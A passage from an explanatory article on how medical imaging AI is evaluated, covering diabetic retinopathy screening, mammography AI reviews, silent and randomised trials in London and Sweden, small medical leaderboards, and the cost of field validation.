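If sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the positive predictive value is 63% when 30% of visits call for referral and 41% when 15% do. The actual values were 42% to 63% in Seattle and 25% to 39% in Atlanta. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap between the cities partly to a higher rate of retinopathy in Seattle, 30% against 15%, but those figures include visits with unreadable photographs. Without those visits, the rates were 16.4% and 12.6%, so most of the difference came from the photography. Staff in Atlanta routinely dilated patients' pupils and retook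 poor pictures, and 2.5% of visits there had unreadable photographs, compared with 16.2% in Seattle.

Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a later, larger test of eight systems approved in Europe, using 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. Unlike the veterans' study, this comparison named the systems.

### Reviews of stored mammograms

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Early reviews gave little reason to replace either of them with AI. A review in *The BMJ* by Karoline Freeman and colleagues, summarised by HealthDay News (2021), included three retrospective studies with 79,910 women. In those studies, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than the consensus of two radiologists.

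Later results were better on average but varied widely. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies with 1.2 million examinations. The average area under the ROC curve, the measure used earlier for melanoma, was 0.89. But the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, ran from 0.73 to 0.96. A clinic adopting such a system could therefore see anything from mediocre to excellent performance.

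Studies also differed on whether AI beat radiologists. In one of the pooled studies the AI scored 0.84 and the radiologists averaged 0.81, while in another the AI scored 0.83 and the radiologists 0.93. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI did better than radiologists in reader studies, where radiologists interpret a prepared set of images for research, but about as well as radiologists' original decisions in ordinary screening. Ciurescu and colleagues found that the AI's scores were almost the same on sets enriched with cancers as on consecutive patients. Together, these results suggest that radiologists, rather than the AI, perform differently in research conditions, although the two reviews did not cover the same studies.

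### One system with two sensitivities

Sensitivity depends on which cancers researchers count, even when the images, system and threshold are fixed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on stored images from 115,973 women in the UK's National Health Service and followed their records for 39 months, long enough to include the next routine screening.

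| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Share flagged by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| At the screening itself | 876 | 91.3% |
| Before the next screening | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| Total | 2,001 | 54.1% |

A company could honestly report a sensitivity of either 91% or 54%. The first radiologist to read each mammogram flagged only 43.7% of the same 2,001 cancers, so the 54% figure is not a sign of a weak system. Some of the cancers found later may not have been visible at the first screening. The 91% figure counts only cancers that the existing programme found, so the programme's own sensitivity is 100% by definition and no AI system could exceed it.

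Kelly and colleagues then connected the system to 12 screening sites in London for about two months in a silent trial, meaning that nobody used its answers in caring for patients. Across 9,266 women, the area under the curve was 0.98, the same as on the stored images when the researchers counted cancers in the same way. The comparison is rough because there were only 73 cancers.

The threshold the researchers had chosen using images about eight years old turned out to be too low. With it, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the team raised the threshold. The AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, still well above the human rate of 4.7% in that period.

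These two findings are compatible because the area under the curve depends only on the order of the women's scores. If a new machine raises everyone's score by the same amount, the order stays the same, but more women cross a fixed threshold. New equipment was one likely cause. On the stored images, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged with a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those imaged with the older one. The patient mix and the human readers' habits had also changed.

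### The Swedish randomised trial

The first randomised trial of AI in breast screening tested what happens when radiologists act on a system's output, which a silent trial can't show. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*) reports the trial's full results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas on the images.

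The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers are often more aggressive than those that screening finds. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
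| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did. An earlier analysis of the trial found that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. A programme can reasonably adopt the system to save radiologists' time, but the trial does not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

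Even a trial of this size was too small to reliably detect a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 590,000 women in each group. The ecancer headline about fewer aggressive cancers overstates the result. There were 43 interval cancers of more aggressive types with AI and 59 without, a difference that chance could easily produce, and Gommers and colleagues report it only descriptively.

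The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is less direct evidence of benefit than it seems. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If screening with AI had still found 338 cancers but the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would have risen to 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers.

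Some of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and finding them early could save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, so harmless findings are less likely to explain the whole gain. Later screening rounds should help to settle the question.

### The model and its workflow

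The Swedish figures reflect the combined effect of a model, a rule for assigning readers, and radiologists who could accept or ignore the model's marks. A held-out set of mammograms contains only images and diagnoses, so it can't be used to measure the effect of the rule or the radiologists.

Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 cancers, a radiologist working alone finds 70, and 60 of the cancers are in both groups. If the radiologist accepts all the model's correct flags, they find 90 together. If the radiologist dismisses half of the 20 that only the model flagged, the total falls to 80. If the radiologist is also less careful when the model flags nothing, and misses half of the 10 that only the radiologist would have found, it falls to 75. The model's sensitivity on a test set would be 80% in all three cases.

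Computer-aided detection software from the early 2000s failed to improve screening accuracy in a large study of ordinary practices and made some measures worse, according to a review by Ciurescu and colleagues. The review also covers newer programmes that gave AI different roles.

| Programme | Role of the AI | Change in cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish trial | Assigned one or two readers and marked images | +29% |
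| ScreenTrustCAD, Stockholm | Replaced one of two readers | +4% |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Supported a single reader | +14% |
| PRAIM, Germany | Supported radiologists who chose to use it | +18% |

The programmes differed in other ways too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the workflow. But a clinic that plans to use AI as a replacement reader can't take the 29% from Sweden as a forecast. The German result comes from 463,094 women, and the recall rate stayed about the same, but the result could be biased because radiologists decided when to use the AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Other changes over the same years could have contributed.

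These results support the better retrospective scores in one respect, because systems that did well on stored mammograms have generally helped detection in real screening programmes, or at least not harmed it.

### Small medical leaderboards

Most medical image models never reach a trial. Researchers compare them on public datasets, often far smaller than ImageNet, where the ranking can be mostly noise. Varoquaux's *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck* presents results from a 2022 analysis with Cheplygina of medical competitions on Kaggle. They compared the winner's lead over the top tenth of entries with the evaluation noise, which they estimated from the differences between public and private scores.

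In contests on diagnosing lung cancer and schizophrenia, the winner's lead was smaller than the noise. The schizophrenia test set had only 120 cases, which at 80% accuracy gives a margin of error of seven points either way, so a one-point lead is almost no evidence that one model is better. In a contest on outlining lung tumours, the top models did worse on the private data, a sign of overfitting. Only the fourth contest, on outlining nerves in about 5,500 images, showed a clear improvement.

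This fits the earlier evidence from 120 Kaggle competitions, where reusing test sets did little damage but the smallest test sets gave unreliable scores. Varoquaux shows a related pattern in published work on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where studies with more participants tended to report lower accuracy. Larger groups may be more varied and harder to classify, and small studies with unimpressive results may be less likely to be published.

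*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) reports that one widely cited collection of medical image tasks has between 30 and 750 examples per task. It also reports that the top entries on the leaderboard for PatchCamelyon, a benchmark of tissue images, were statistically indistinguishable.

Their remedy is to split the same data into training and test sets many times, retrain the model on each split and average the scores. Let σ² be the variance of the score from a single split, and let τ measure how strongly the scores from two splits vary together. With *K* splits, the variance of the average is

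$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau$$

The first term shrinks as *K* grows, but the second approaches τ because every split reuses the same patients. In experiments that included tissue images, using 20 splits reduced the noise as much as using a test set about 11 times as large. In that best case, 200 test images would be as informative as 2,200, and the margin at 80% accuracy would shrink from 5.5 points to 1.7.

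The method is useful for comparing ways of training a model. It does not measure one finished model more precisely, since each split produces a new one, and it can't add patients from another hospital. It also multiplies the amount of training needed. The extra training may still be worthwhile, because in the earlier chest X-ray results 16 pretrained networks were too close to rank.

### What field validation costs

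A trial in real clinics measures what matters most to patients, but it takes years. The Swedish trial enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its full results in January 2026, when the AI system it tested was at least four years old. It also covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were fairly experienced. A hospital with a newer system or different equipment has to decide how much of the result applies.

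Ciurescu and colleagues found no clear trend in accuracy between studies published in 2019 and those published in 2025. But the estimates are uncertain enough that accuracy could have improved substantially, and the studies covered different populations.

When a disease is rare, a field test needs many examinations. To compare a model with radiologists within one group of women, such as an ethnic minority, Kelly and colleagues recommend 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, which they say corresponds to 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the rate of cancers found in their own silent trial, reaching that number would take about 19,000 to 25,000 examinations.

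Errors in the reference diagnoses also affect the results of field tests. Doctors can't biopsy every woman who attends screening, so in the London trial, a cancer that the AI flagged but the ordinary readers missed would have counted as a false alarm. A randomised trial reduces this problem because doctors follow up the AI's findings, but it still takes years to learn which cancers each group missed. For eye disease, the reference diagnosis usually comes from a panel of specialists, who can disagree about the mildest cases.

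These costs have to be weighed against the consequences of a wrong decision. Lee and colleagues estimated that a good enough system could save the veterans' service $1.5 million to $1.8 million in ophthalmologists' time per 100,000 screenings, before installation costs. They compared systems on stored photographs, which put no patients at risk, and found one that missed a quarter of the most advanced cases. Their test was retrospective, but selecting ordinary visits and keeping the bad photographs made it much more realistic.

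A silent trial is slower but still far quicker than a randomised one. In London, two weeks were enough to discover that the threshold was wrong, because recall rates can be measured long before anyone knows which women have cancer. A hospital that wants to replace a tested system with a newer version could run both on the same recent images, then run the new one silently for a few months. This would catch large losses of accuracy and badly set thresholds, but it would not show how radiologists respond to the new system's marks or whether fewer women develop cancer between screenings.
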